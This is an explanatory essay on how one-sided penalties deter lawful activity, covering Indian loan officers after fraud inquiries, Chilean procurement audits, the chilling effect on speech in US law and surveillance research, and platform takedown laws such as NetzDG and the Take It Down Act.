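### Bailing out a borrower to hide a default

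When a firm cannot repay, the officer can record a default and take the penalty, or he can lend the firm enough to repay the old loan and try another project. Bankers call this evergreening. The new loan has to be much larger than the old one, because only part of it goes into the business. If the firm borrowed 100 rupees at 10% interest, and a successful project doubles the money invested, the officer has to lend it about 244 rupees. The firm uses 110 to clear its old debt and invests the other 134. If the project succeeds, the firm ends up with 269, just enough to repay the 244 with interest.

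So the officer avoids a default on 100 rupees now and risks one on 244 next year. Whether this benefits him depends on how fast the penalty grows with the size of the default. In the table below, the firm has a 50% chance of failing again, and the officer's penalty for a default on the first loan is 10 points under ordinary scrutiny. Scrutiny next year is ordinary in every row, and the table leaves out what he earns by lending.

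| Penalty | Scrutiny this year | Cost of admitting the default | Average cost of evergreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for any default | Ordinary | 10 | 5 |
| Same for any default | Double | 20 | 5 |
| Proportional to the default | Ordinary | 10 | 12.2 |
| Proportional to the default | Double | 20 | 12.2 |

If the penalty is the same for any default, an officer can lower the expected penalty by evergreening (lending a struggling firm new money to repay its old loan) whenever the firm has some chance of recovering. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the default, evergreening lowers the expected penalty at these odds only when the officer expects scrutiny to ease before the new loan falls due. A temporary crackdown can therefore encourage officers to hide bad loans.

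Actual penalties seem to have risen little with the size of the fraud. The Commission published the punishments of 76 senior bank officials, whose frauds were probably large. Forty-six took pay cuts, 21 lost their jobs, and only one faced criminal charges. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that investigators could wait until several of an officer's loans look suspicious, and that proven fraud could then bring a much heavier punishment. They warn that under this approach a banker accused of a large fraud might be especially tempted to bribe the investigators.

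### Lending after a fraud

To test the model, the economists needed a case where some officers faced more scrutiny than others. They used the discovery of a fraud, because investigators tended to find more frauds where they had already found one. In a typical year, only 0.08% of branches reported a suspected fraud. In the year after a discovery, the chance of a report was 2.3 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about 29 times the usual rate. The increase then fell by half, and after three years it had disappeared.

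The Reserve Bank had records of frauds that banks reported between 1980 and 2006, and quarterly lending figures for over 43,000 branches. The economists combined these in an event study, which lines up cases by the date of an event and compares what happens before and after it. They compared credit growth at each affected branch with growth at other branches in the same quarter, allowing for each branch's usual growth rate.

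Credit at an average branch grew by 3.5% a quarter. In the quarter after a fraud was discovered, growth at the affected branches was 3.7 percentage points lower, so their lending stopped growing. Growth stayed about 2 points lower in each of the next seven quarters. When the economists followed branches for longer, growth remained lower for eleven quarters, and the gap added up to 21%. The affected branches still grew over this period, but only about half as fast as usual. The fraudulent loans were too small to explain the difference.

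The slowdown may have had causes other than fear. Credit at these branches had grown unusually fast in some quarters before the discovery, so part of the slowdown may have been a return to normal. A branch that loses its manager to an inquiry may also lend less for a while.

Neighboring branches provide a better test because they had no newly discovered fraud of their own. At other branches of the same bank in the same town, credit fell by about 0.7% in the quarter after the discovery, roughly one-fourth of the drop at the affected branch. The chance of finding a fraud at these branches had also risen, by 0.9 percentage points. The drop did not last, but other banks in the town did not noticeably lend more to make up for it. Banerjee and Duflo report an earlier estimate that a whole bank's lending fell by 3% to 5% in the month after a corruption investigation there.

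Fear of prosecution explains the results for private banks less well. The estimates for the year of discovery and the years after it add up to a drop of about 12 points at private banks and 8 at state-owned ones before 1999, and 10 and 7 points after that. The private-bank estimates are less precise, so the difference may be due to chance. But loan officers counted as public servants because the state owned their banks, so the anti-corruption law cannot easily explain a similar drop at private banks. Disruption and the banks' own discipline probably account for some of the fall at both kinds of bank.

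Most of the paper's margins of error are also too small, because they were calculated as if each quarter at a branch were independent evidence. In a check that corrected for this, the estimates for three of the eight quarters after the discovery were no longer clearly different from zero, although the large drop in the first quarter still was.

### Which loans disappeared

After a discovery, branches seem to have moved toward safer industries. Banerjee and colleagues used each industry's repayment record from 1992 to predict what share of a branch's loans would be late. In the year before a discovery, this predicted share was about 7 percentage points above normal, so the branches had been taking unusual risks. In the year after, it fell to about 8 points below normal. With another measure of industry risk, the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

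The share of late loans rose by 6 to 10 percentage points in the years after a discovery. The economists conclude that the branches had mostly lost good loans. A higher threshold for lending should have lowered the share, since a careful officer would drop his weakest borrowers first. However, inspectors were also searching these branches for bad loans and marking more of them as late, which would raise the share even if officers chose their borrowers as before.

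Some of the fall in lending probably did no harm. Inspectors may have exposed failing firms that officers had been keeping alive with new loans, and those firms would then have stopped getting credit. But lending fell by much more than the sums involved in the frauds, and many Indian firms could have used more credit profitably. On balance the fall probably did more harm than good, though nobody has measured how many bad loans and bribes the threat of an inquiry prevented.

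The evidence that officers hid defaults is weaker. If they were evergreening, late loans should have dipped while scrutiny was high and jumped a year later, when some of the rescued firms failed anyway. The figures follow this order. Growth in late credit was about 6 points above normal in the year of the discovery, 1.6 points below it the next year, and 4 points above it the year after that. But the dip could easily be due to chance, and the later jump is only marginally significant. The records also do not track individual loans from year to year, so they cannot show whether any particular failing firm got a rescue loan.

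### How a rare inquiry can deter

The Central Vigilance Commission rejected the bankers' claim that they were too frightened to lend. It reported in 2000 that it had received 1,916 cases from state-owned banks the year before, a tiny number compared with the volume of lending. Out of every 100 cases, it said it would advise a major penalty in 28, a minor one in 32, and a warning or no penalty at all in 40. (The paper also says that 55% of the credit cases led to advice for a major penalty, which is too high to fit these figures.)

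An officer makes many loans over a career, so the risk to an officer was greater than the rate of cases per loan. About 72% of the cases, or roughly 1,380, concerned credit. State-owned banks had about 45,000 branches, so there was one credit case a year for about every 32 branches. At that rate, an average branch would have one every 32 years, which is about the length of a career. Many officers would have known a colleague who went through an inquiry.

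A rare penalty can also deter people if it is large compared with what they gain by taking the risk. Suppose a loan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an inquiry, and an inquiry would make the officer lose 500 points. His expected loss is half a point, so he will make the loan if it earns him 2 points but not if it earns him a tenth of a point. The Commission's record of clearing people would not reassure him much, because he would spend years under suspicion before it cleared him. Deterrence can itself keep the number of cases low, since officers who avoid risky loans leave fewer defaults to investigate.

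### Changes to the law

In January 1999 the Commission added a chapter on state-owned banks to its manual. The chapter assured bankers only that a loss "need not necessarily become the subject matter of a vigilance inquiry." After this change, lending still fell by about as much as before when a fraud was discovered. In April 2004 the government went further and removed lower-level loan officers from the Commission's jurisdiction. Banerjee and colleagues studied an earlier period, so their results do not show whether lending then recovered.

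Indian governments have also tried to protect officials by requiring approval before they can be investigated. The New Indian Express' *17A* traces this requirement to a 1969 directive that covered senior officials, including those in nationalized banks. The Supreme Court struck the directive down in 1997. The government restored the requirement in a 2003 law, which the Court struck down in 2014 because it violated the principle of equality.

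The current approval rule, section 17A of the Prevention of Corruption Act, took effect in July 2018 and covers public servants of every rank. It requires police to get approval from the government, or from whoever can dismiss the official, before they investigate a decision he made as part of his job. According to The Indian Express' *Why SC said Section 17A of anti-corruption law does not protect*, the authority has three months to respond and can extend that by one month. Police do not need approval if they arrest someone on the spot for taking a bribe.

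On January 13, 2026, two Supreme Court judges disagreed about whether section 17A is constitutional. Saxena (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Delivers Spilt Verdict On Validity Of Section 17A* that Justice B.V. Nagarathna wanted to strike it down because she thought it protects corrupt officials and honest ones don't need protection. Justice K.V. Viswanathan thought that removing such protection would cause "policy paralysis". He voted to keep the section, provided that independent anti-corruption ombudsmen, the national Lokpal and the state Lokayuktas, decide whether to approve an investigation. The judges sent the case to the Chief Justice for a larger bench to settle, according to Hindustan Times' *SC delivers split verdict on sanction for graft probes against public servants*.

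The Supreme Court of India has since limited what the section covers. In *Tejaram vs State Of Rajasthan* (2026), a police constable accused of demanding a bribe argued that investigators should have obtained approval first. The Court ruled against him on October 16 because demanding a bribe is not an official decision.

The lending study gives some support to Viswanathan's concern, since credit fell even at branches with no newly discovered fraud. But Nagarathna's objection is also serious, especially when the ministers who approve an investigation may have taken part in the suspect decision. Section 17A gives loan officers no new reason to make good loans. Banerjee and Duflo propose making bankers care about profits and letting a long, honest career protect them when they make an occasional mistake. Bankers would then gain more from a good loan and suffer less for an honest mistake, and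 investigators would not need anyone's permission to look into a bribe.

### Purchasing officers in Chile

Purchasing officers in Chile kept buying after an audit but changed how they bought. A Chilean public body can hold an auction, in which any qualified firm may bid, or contract directly with a supplier it chooses. The government was promoting auctions because they are more open. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) studied purchases from 2011 and 2012, comparing public bodies just above and just below the cutoffs that the national comptroller used to select bodies to audit. The comptroller audited a larger share of those above the cutoffs, so the comparison could separate the effect of an audit from other differences. Audited bodies moved from auctions to direct contracts, and officers justified more than half of this shift as responses to emergencies.

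The comptroller's checklist contained 53 possible checks that applied especially to auctions but only 4 to 7 for direct contracts. An officer with a 2% chance of making a mistake on each item would have a 66% chance of at least one mistake over 53 items, but only an 11% chance over 6. In practice, auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many infractions. Legal penalties were fairly rare, but 73% of officers in a survey thought the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. They also worried about their careers and reputations.

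Total spending did not fall. Indian banks could buy government bonds when their officers were afraid to lend, but public bodies still needed supplies. Competition among suppliers did fall, and more contracts went to firms that had sold to the same public body before. Prices also seem to have risen for the products that Gerardino and colleagues could compare.

A direct contract is sometimes the better choice, as in a real emergency or when only one firm sells the product, so not every lost auction was a mistake. But when audits check auctions far more thoroughly than direct contracts, officers have a reason to avoid auctions even when one would suit the purchase better. The comptroller could reduce that bias without auditing less, by examining direct contracts more often or punishing their misuse more heavily.

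## Speakers who stay silent for fear of a mistaken judgment

At a rally in Washington during the Vietnam War, eighteen-year-old Robert Watts told a laughing crowd that if the army made him carry a rifle, he would want President Johnson in his sights first. A court convicted him of threatening the president. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Watts had been exaggerating to make a political point. People who followed the case could still see that a joke might lead to a criminal trial.

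Lawyers call this kind of silence a "chilling effect." Most American lawyers still start from the account in Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). He defines a law as having a chilling effect when it deters speech protected by the First Amendment (the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech), although legislators aimed the law at something else. A law meant to deter threats has a chilling effect if it also deters jokes.

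### Schauer's case for favoring speakers

Schauer's argument begins with the fact that courts make mistakes. Witnesses lie, records go missing and juries misread jokes, so some people who broke no law lose their cases and some who broke it win. Speakers know this, and those whose words are lawful but close to the legal limit have the most to fear, because even a small mistake by the court could make them lose. Many of them therefore say nothing, or say something milder.

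If plaintiffs need stronger evidence to win, fewer lawful speakers will lose, but more liars will escape liability. Schauer thinks silencing lawful speech generally does more harm than leaving some unlawful speech unpunished, so he wants rules that favor speakers.

If punishing a lawful speaker does four times as much harm as excusing an unlawful one, then under the threshold formula a judge should be at least 80% sure before ruling against a speaker. The real ratio depends on how much a society values speech, so people can accept everything Schauer believes about courts' mistakes and still disagree with him about the rules.

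### When a lawful speaker stays silent

Suppose a reporter has a true and lawful story, and the man it describes will sue her if she publishes it. She gains g from publishing. The court will wrongly rule against her with probability q, in which case she pays damages of D, and she pays defense costs of c whether she wins or loses. She will publish only if

g > qD + c.

A reporter will publish a story only if she expects to gain more than it costs her, which economists call a participation condition. Suppose she would gain 20 from publishing, would spend 10 on her defense, and has a 10% chance of wrongly being ordered to pay 150 in damages. Her expected cost is 15 + 10 = 25, so she stays silent to avoid an expected loss of 5, even if her readers would have gained 100 from the story. Society as a whole loses a large benefit, because the damages would only have moved money from her to the man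 who sued. The cost to society of publishing would have been the 10 she spent on lawyers, plus whatever the other side and the court spent.

Speech is especially vulnerable to this problem because speakers receive so little of the value of what they say. A newspaper that discovers that drinking water is unsafe can't charge everyone who stops drinking it, whereas a baker gets paid for every loaf. The condition also leaves out what readers gain. Celebrity gossip that earns its publisher 30 will be published under the same legal risk, even if it is worth only 5 to its readers.

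The Supreme Court described the same calculation in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about threats. *Fear and Free Speech* (Norton, 2025) quotes the Court's list of reasons a speaker might hold back: fear of misjudging whether a statement is a threat, fear that the legal system will misjudge it, and fear of legal costs in any event. The two fears of misjudgment raise the speaker's estimate of q, and the legal costs are c.

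### How libel law favors speakers

In 1964 the Supreme Court gave speakers more protection from libel suits. The *New York Times* had printed an advertisement in which supporters of Martin Luther King criticized how the Alabama police treated civil rights protesters. The advertisement contained some inaccuracies, and an Alabama jury awarded a city official $500,000. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Court overturned the verdict, reasoning that people who debate freely will inevitably make some false statements.

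Since then, a public official who sues for libel has had to prove "actual malice." The term means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that the speaker felt ill will. Courts later applied the standard to other public figures. An honest mistake about a politician no longer makes the speaker liable for damages. Even if a court wrongly decides that a true story is false, it will usually still rule for the reporter, because she believed the story.

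In the example, the standard might cut her chance of wrongly losing from 10% to 2%. Her expected cost would fall to 13, and she would publish. But the standard can make a lawsuit more expensive, because the plaintiff's lawyers need to find out what she knew, which may mean going through her notes and questioning her editors.

| Rule | Chance of wrongly losing | Damages | Defense costs | Expected cost | Choice if she gains 20 |
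|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary libel law | 10% | 150 | 10 | 25 | Stay silent |
| Actual malice | 2% | 150 | 10 | 13 | Publish |
| Actual malice with a costlier defense | 2% | 150 | 18 | 21 | Stay silent |
| Cap on damages | 10% | 80 | 10 | 18 | Publish |

This protection can leave people harmed by false stories without compensation. A politician whom a newspaper falsely accuses of taking bribes gets no damages if the reporter was merely careless. The standard also gives reporters less reason to check their facts, because they are no longer liable for carelessness that falls short of recklessness.

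### Paying people to take the risk

The economist Ivan Png offered a different remedy in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986). Some people give up an activity because a court might wrongly hold them liable. Png found that subsidizing the activity can bring them back, while high damages keep them careful.

To see why both are necessary, suppose the reporter can choose whether to check her story. Publishing is worth 56 to her and checking costs 36, so she still gains 20 if she checks. A court will rule against her 10% of the time if she checked and 40% of the time if she didn't. Her defense still costs 10.

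| Policy | Publish after checking | Publish without checking | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages of 150 | −5 | −14 | 0 |
| Damages of 80 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Damages of 150 and a subsidy of 6 | 1 | −8 | 0 |

The speaker stays silent when damages are 150. Cutting damages to 80 leads her to publish, but without checking the story. If damages stay at 150 and everyone who publishes receives 6, she checks the story and publishes it.

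The subsidy works because she receives it whether or not she checks, so it doesn't affect that choice. Checking costs 36 and reduces her chance of losing by 30 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if damages exceed 120 (36 ÷ 0.3). If courts make more mistakes of either kind, checking reduces her chance of losing by less, so damages have to rise to keep her careful. Higher damages also raise the expected cost of mistaken rulings against careful reporters, which the subsidy offsets.

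A subsidy could also take a form other than cash, such as a fund that pays every reporter's defense costs. This would be worth 10 to her, and she would check and publish. But a subsidy above 14 would make publishing unchecked stories profitable, and people with no means of checking would start doing it. Someone also has to decide who counts as a reporter. If the government decides, it can withhold the money from critics, which would give them a new reason to keep quiet.

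### Speech on both sides

Norton disputes the assumption that a rule favoring speakers produces more speech. In *Counterman*, a stranger sent hundreds of disturbing messages to a musician and kept getting around her attempts to block him. She stopped walking alone and going to public events, and she canceled performances. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors in such cases must prove that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his words would frighten his target. Norton, who worked on Colorado's side of the case, objects that the Court went into detail about how fear of punishment silences speakers but not about how threats silence their targets.

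Schauer's preference for speech can settle a libel case, where a court weighs one person's speech against another's reputation, but not a case like C.W.'s, where both sides' speech is at stake. One rule may silence people who joke about violence, and another may silence musicians, journalists and election officials. If the Court's ruling encourages ten people to joke but leaves a dozen targets too frightened to perform, it has reduced the amount of speech.

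Norton argues that threats and stalking silence people at least as directly and often as the prospect of punishment does. She gives good examples but no count that would allow a comparison, so her evidence is no better than the Court's. Her objection to the Court's reasoning still succeeds, because the Court considered only the speakers whom fear of punishment might silence. The conflict between protecting them and protecting the targets of threats may also be narrower than it looks. For instance, a law against repeated unwanted contact might have protected C.W. without requiring a court to decide what any single message meant.

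### Whether anyone has measured the effect

The legal scholar Leslie Kendrick accepts that harsher laws probably deter some speech. In a 2013 article that Norton and others cite, she objects that courts use the chilling effect to choose between particular rules without knowing how much speech each rule would deter. She suspects that judges choose largely by their intuitions about who deserves blame.

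The reporter gains 20 from publishing, pays 10 to defend the story in court, and pays another 150 in damages if she loses. She will therefore publish whenever her chance of wrongly losing is below 6.7%. A rule that lowers that chance to 5% is enough. Lowering it further to 2% wouldn't change her decision, but it would make it harder for victims of false stories to win. A court that doesn't know her gains or her risks can't tell which rule it needs.

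Bedi (2021), in *The Myth of the Chilling Effect*, tried to measure the effect by comparing reviews written under different rules. He paid 318 Americans, recruited online, $2 each to write a very negative review of a restaurant where they had recently had a terrible experience. One group had no restrictions. A second could not use ten listed words, such as "putrid" and "vile," and a third could not use foul, racially charged or offensive language. Anyone who broke the rules would lose the $2. Nobody in a pilot test had used any of this language, so the bans should have changed the reviews only if people were avoiding more than they had to.

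Reviews written under the broad ban scored 34.6 for positive tone on a text-analysis program's scale, compared with 23.9 for reviews written without restrictions. Reviews under the narrow ban scored 29.2. Bedi reports that this was also significantly higher than the score without restrictions (p = 0.032), but his averages and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.3, so he may have misplaced a decimal point. There is good evidence of an effect only for the broad ban, which fits the idea that vague rules deter more than clear ones.

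The broad ban led people to add positive words, but they used as many negative words as before. Bedi then showed 30 of the reviews to 146 other people and asked how likely they would be to eat at each restaurant. Reviews from all three groups put these readers off about equally. He concludes that restrictions may make people more civil without changing what they manage to say.

This experiment does not fully support his title. Participants received their $2 only if they wrote a review, so they lost as much by staying silent as by breaking the rules, whereas the reporter in the earlier example can avoid all risk by saying nothing. With only ten reviews from each group, he could also have missed a moderate change in how persuasive the reviews were. Someone who might lose $2 over a restaurant review also has much less to fear than someone who might lose a house over a story about a politician.

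### Fear of penalties and fear of other people

Penney argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) that Schauer's account is too narrow and has little evidence behind it. Schauer wrote when economic analysis was becoming popular in American law schools, and he treated speakers as people who weigh the risk of punishment. Penney thinks people who are unsure what they may say mostly try to fit in with what others seem to approve of, often by saying something more conventional instead of falling silent. Bedi's reviewers, who softened their tone but kept their complaints, behaved much as Penney would expect.

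The two explanations call for different remedies. If a reporter stays silent because she fears damages, a court can get her to publish again by lowering them, but libel reform will do little if she fears her neighbors' disapproval. Adding disapproval to the participation condition as another deterrent would not cover people who conform out of habit and never consider speaking up.

The evidence for conformity is mixed. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several earlier surveys. In one, Hampton (2014) asked 1,801 American adults how willing they were to discuss the National Security Agency's surveillance programs, which the former contractor Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013. People who thought they held the minority opinion were less willing to discuss the subject anywhere, as Penney's account predicts. But Oz and Yanik (2024)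 found that among 484 Turkish users of the social network X, those who felt more watched by the government were less willing to speak out, and it made no difference whether they thought most people agreed with them.

Penney's earlier survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), also suggests that fear of penalties is important. It asked people how they would react to several hypothetical situations. They expected a legal notice addressed to them personally, or government surveillance, to inhibit them more than the other situations, which included a general law against cyberbullying. The participation condition predicts this, because a personal notice makes punishment seem more likely. However, the respondents were only guessing what they would do.

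### Reading and searching under surveillance

Researchers can observe what people read more easily than what they decide not to say. Penney compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects before and after the Snowden revelations of June 2013, using records of more than 81 million page views. Keller reports in *The Chilling Effect Is Real* (2016) that traffic to articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by almost 30%. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so if these readers were afraid, they probably feared that someone would mistake their curiosity for something worse.

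Comparisons over time cannot fully separate fear from other changes, such as a loss of public interest in terrorism, but other data from the same months make fear more plausible. Festic and colleagues describe a study by Marthews and Tucker (2017) of Google searches in 41 countries, which found a drop in searches for personally sensitive terms and for terms that might get a person into trouble with the government. They also cite Rosso and colleagues (2020), who found a sharp rise in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. Some people evidently kept searching but moved to where they thought nobody was watching, so a fall in traffic on one site overstates how much reading they gave up.

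In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a later book, Penney writes that the threat of surveillance deterred tens of millions of people, and perhaps more, from informing themselves online. That figure is an extrapolation, because his Wikipedia data count page views rather than people and cover 48 articles.

Festic and colleagues ran a randomized experiment to isolate the effect of feeling watched. Over six weeks in 2023, they sent 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, a participant had a 70% chance of getting a version that drew attention to the collection of personal data. For example, one ordinary article covered new abortion bans in American states, while the data-collection version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared someone would use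 the data against them.

After reading about data collection, people were slightly less comfortable sharing their opinion on the topic online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to search for information about it or answer a personal question. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of being comfortable doing each, the estimates imply a drop to about 47% for searching and about 44% for answering. These two measures came close to real behavior, because participants had to paste in a search result or answer the question.

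The experiment shows that what people read can make them more guarded, but it is less clear that this happened because they felt watched. The articles about data collection raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter of the effect on sharing opinions. The articles may have worked mainly by describing a particular danger, such as what might happen to women who used the apps. The researchers also dropped two topics for which the articles had not made people feel more watched, which could have made the results look stronger.

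The effect also did not clearly build up. Participants who happened to receive more of the articles about data collection were less comfortable searching, but not detectably less comfortable sharing opinions or answering personal questions. Over the six weeks, participants in general became about 0.23 points more comfortable sharing opinions, which is more than a single article reduced that comfort.

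### What surveys of self-censorship can show

People report much more self-censorship than the experiments find. Festic and colleagues report that when Latzer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,202 Swiss internet users, between 20% and 45% said they held back from various online activities because of data collection. In August 2025, a survey of 813 people for the Freedom Forum, an American free-speech organization, found that 65% were afraid to speak freely.

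The reasons people gave in the Freedom Forum survey lend some support to both Norton and Penney. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) reports that 42% mentioned violence, 37% tension with family and friends, and 33% how others would see them. Asked separately about government punishment or retaliation, 27% said they were afraid to post controversial thoughts online. Most of these fears would remain even if courts made libel cases harder to win.

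Younger people were more afraid to speak. In Generation Z, 82% said they did not speak freely and 44% feared losing their jobs over their views, compared with 58% and 21% of baby boomers. Calvert suggests that older people may have less to lose because many are retired or financially secure. That would fit the participation condition, since a retired person has no salary at risk.

Surveys like these measure fear, and it is hard to estimate lost speech from that. A person who says she is afraid to speak freely may have kept quiet about corruption at work or about her sister's new boyfriend. The survey does not distinguish between the two, and most people would welcome some of the silence. It also does not show whether she kept quiet at all, or whether she would have spoken under a different law.

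People also have reasons to answer inaccurately. Bedi notes that respondents may want to present themselves in a certain way, and he quotes Kendrick's warning about interviews with journalists. Some journalists may not want to admit that they dropped a story out of fear, while others may blame the law for a story they dropped for another reason. Where the danger is serious, answers can understate the law's effect. Festic and colleagues report that Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after its national security law took effect and found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. But the people with the most to fear from that law may have been the least likely to answer honestly, or at all.

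Maaß and colleagues (2024) avoided these problems by studying what people actually posted. They examined more than 7 million comments on ten German political and media Facebook pages, from before and after a law against online hate speech that put pressure on websites to remove users' posts. According to Festic and colleagues' summary, deletions rose slightly, but there was no sign that people wrote fewer comments or changed their tone. The substance of the comments could still have changed, since counting comments does not detect missing arguments.

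### How the US Supreme Court treats claims of silence

American judges have to decide these cases without good measurements. In *Chill*, a *Texas Law Review* article, Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026) found the word "chill" in 110 of the 839 Supreme Court cases that mention speech and the First Amendment. They argue that the Court has never explained how much chilling is enough to bring a lawsuit or to win one, and that justices invoke the idea when it supports the result they want.

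To sue in federal court, a person needs "standing," which requires an actual or imminent injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people complained that the army's surveillance of political groups discouraged them from speaking and organizing. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a "subjective 'chill'" was not a sufficient injury. It did the same in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), when lawyers and journalists said they were avoiding confidential calls abroad because the government might be listening. They could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was likely to, and nobody could have, because the National Security Agency does not tell people whom it monitors.

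The Court has let similar complaints go ahead. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), it allowed a man to challenge the government's decision to label three foreign films "political propaganda," because showing them could have damaged his reputation and chances of re-election. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), it allowed a political group to challenge an Ohio law against false statements about candidates. No prosecution was pending, but the group faced a credible threat of one. *Chill* points out that people censored themselves in all four cases.

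The participation condition offers a partial defense of the Court. The film exhibitor and the political group could each identify a penalty and give some reason to expect it, while the people in *Laird* and *Clapper* could say only that they were afraid. A court might reasonably want evidence that the expected penalty is more than zero, since otherwise anyone could challenge any law by claiming to have kept quiet. This defense is weak for *Clapper* because only the government knew how often it listened to such calls.

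In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a California rule that required charities to give the state a tax form listing their major donors, which they already sent to the federal government. The state said it kept the names secret. The Court struck the rule down by six votes to three because it might discourage people from donating. Justice Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the Court no longer required charities to show any actual burden. The lawyers who challenged a surveillance law in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) had at least described conversations they were avoiding.

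Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky propose that a claim of chilled speech should be enough to bring a case. Courts would then strike down in full any law that chills speech, unless the government could justify the law or show that a narrower ruling would be enough. Their proposal would help people who now cannot challenge a law that silences them. It would also make courts rely heavily on people's own reports of fear, and 65% of Americans report some fear.

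What people spend to avoid a risk is better evidence of how much they fear it than what they say. The lawyers and journalists in *Clapper* told the Court that they had begun traveling to meet people they would otherwise have phoned. Few people would pay for travel just to support a complaint. The Court refused to count the expense, reasoning that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen.

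## Websites and banks punished only for what they miss

If a law punishes a company for leaving an unlawful post on its website but not for deleting a lawful one, deleting is the safer choice. The company also gains almost nothing from keeping any single post. Because it can delete the post, the person who wrote it can't decide whether publishing is worth the risk of a lawsuit, as a reporter can with a story.

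Such a law is still a one-sided penalty, but it punishes errors of omission. The school nurse would face this kind of penalty if the head teacher reprimanded her only when a contagious child stayed in class. She would start sending children home for a sniffle, so she would act more often and the children would miss more lessons. Similarly, regulators fine banks for failing to report transfers that may be money laundering, which usually means moving money to hide its criminal origin, but not for reporting innocent ones.

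### Deleting without checking

Suppose someone complains about a post, and let p be the chance that it is unlawful. If the company leaves an unlawful post up, it loses F on average, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes it. If it deletes a lawful post, it loses w, perhaps a little advertising income or an annoyed user. Deleting is cheaper when pF is larger than (1 − p)w, which gives

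p > w / (w + F).

The threshold for deleting falls as the fine rises. If w is zero, the company will delete any post that has even a tiny chance of being unlawful.

The company could also pay someone to check whether a complaint is justified. Suppose a check costs $5 and always gives the right answer, F is $500, w is $1, and one complaint in five is justified. Leaving the post up then costs $100 on average, checking it costs $5, and deleting it unread costs 80 cents, so the company deletes it unread. Raising F to $5,000 doesn't change that decision. But if a wrongly deleted post cost the company $20, deleting unread would cost $16 on average, and the company would check.

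So raising the fine for missed posts makes a company check complaints only up to a point. In the example, an F of $10 would be too low to make it check, because leaving the post up would cost only $2. Once the fine is too high, the company checks only if deleting lawful posts also costs it something.

### Three takedown laws

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. It required social media platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful posts within seven days, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. To limit excessive deletion, lawmakers allowed more time for complicated cases. Fines for violations could reach €50 million, as Leuzinger notes, but the law set no fine for deleting a lawful post.

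American copyright law has a milder rule. A website doesn't owe damages for a user's infringement if it promptly removes the material after the copyright owner complains. The user can send a counter-notice, and the website can then restore the material unless the owner sues. Anyone who knowingly lies in a complaint may have to pay damages. This gives people who complain a reason to be careful, but the website still has little reason to check whether a complaint is valid.

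The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images, including those made with AI, published without the consent of the person shown. Platforms must remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. The Act protects platforms from claims over images they removed in good faith, even if the images turn out to be lawful.

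| Law | Deadline for removal | Cost of leaving unlawful material up | Cost of removing lawful material | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG | 24 hours or 7 days, with exceptions | Fines of up to €50 million | No fine | From 2021, ask the platform to reconsider |
| US copyright law | Promptly | Possible damages | None if the website follows the procedure | Send a counter-notice |
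| Take It Down Act | 48 hours | Up to $53,088 per violation | None if the platform acted in good faith | The Act provides no procedure |

The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of NetzDG. It requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and a way to contest it, so careless deletions now create some work for the platforms.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the Take It Down Act's removal rules on May 19, 2026. By the next day, it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. On September 23, the FTC was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and no fine or lawsuit against a platform seems to have become public by then.

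The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also asked platforms to explain their decisions when they refuse to remove an image. He did not ask them to do the same for users whose images they remove. Refusing a request therefore takes more work than granting it, which adds to the pressure from the fine to remove images.

### How much lawful speech platforms delete

The highest estimate of excessive deletion comes from *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), a report by the think tank The Future of Free Speech. Legal experts examined several thousand comments that had disappeared from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels, and judged whether each was legal in its country. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were legal. The think tank suggests that platforms may have deleted too much to avoid NetzDG's fines.

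Comparison with other countries suggests that the German law played only a small role in the deletion of legal comments. In Sweden, 94.6% of deleted comments on both Facebook and YouTube were legal, and in France 92.1% on Facebook and 87.5% on YouTube, according to Techdirt's *European Content Removal Laws Are Scrubbing The Internet Of Completely Legal Content*. Most deleted comments were legal in all these countries, partly because pages and platforms have their own rules. A gardening page, for example, may delete a legal advertisement for sunglasses.

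The German share could also be high because the law deterred people from posting illegal comments. Platforms would then have fewer of them to delete, and legal comments would make up more of the deletions. The share also doesn't measure how likely a legal comment was to stay up. A platform that deletes 1,000 of a million legal comments does much less damage than one that deletes 1,000 of 2,000, even if 99% of the deleted comments are legal in both cases.

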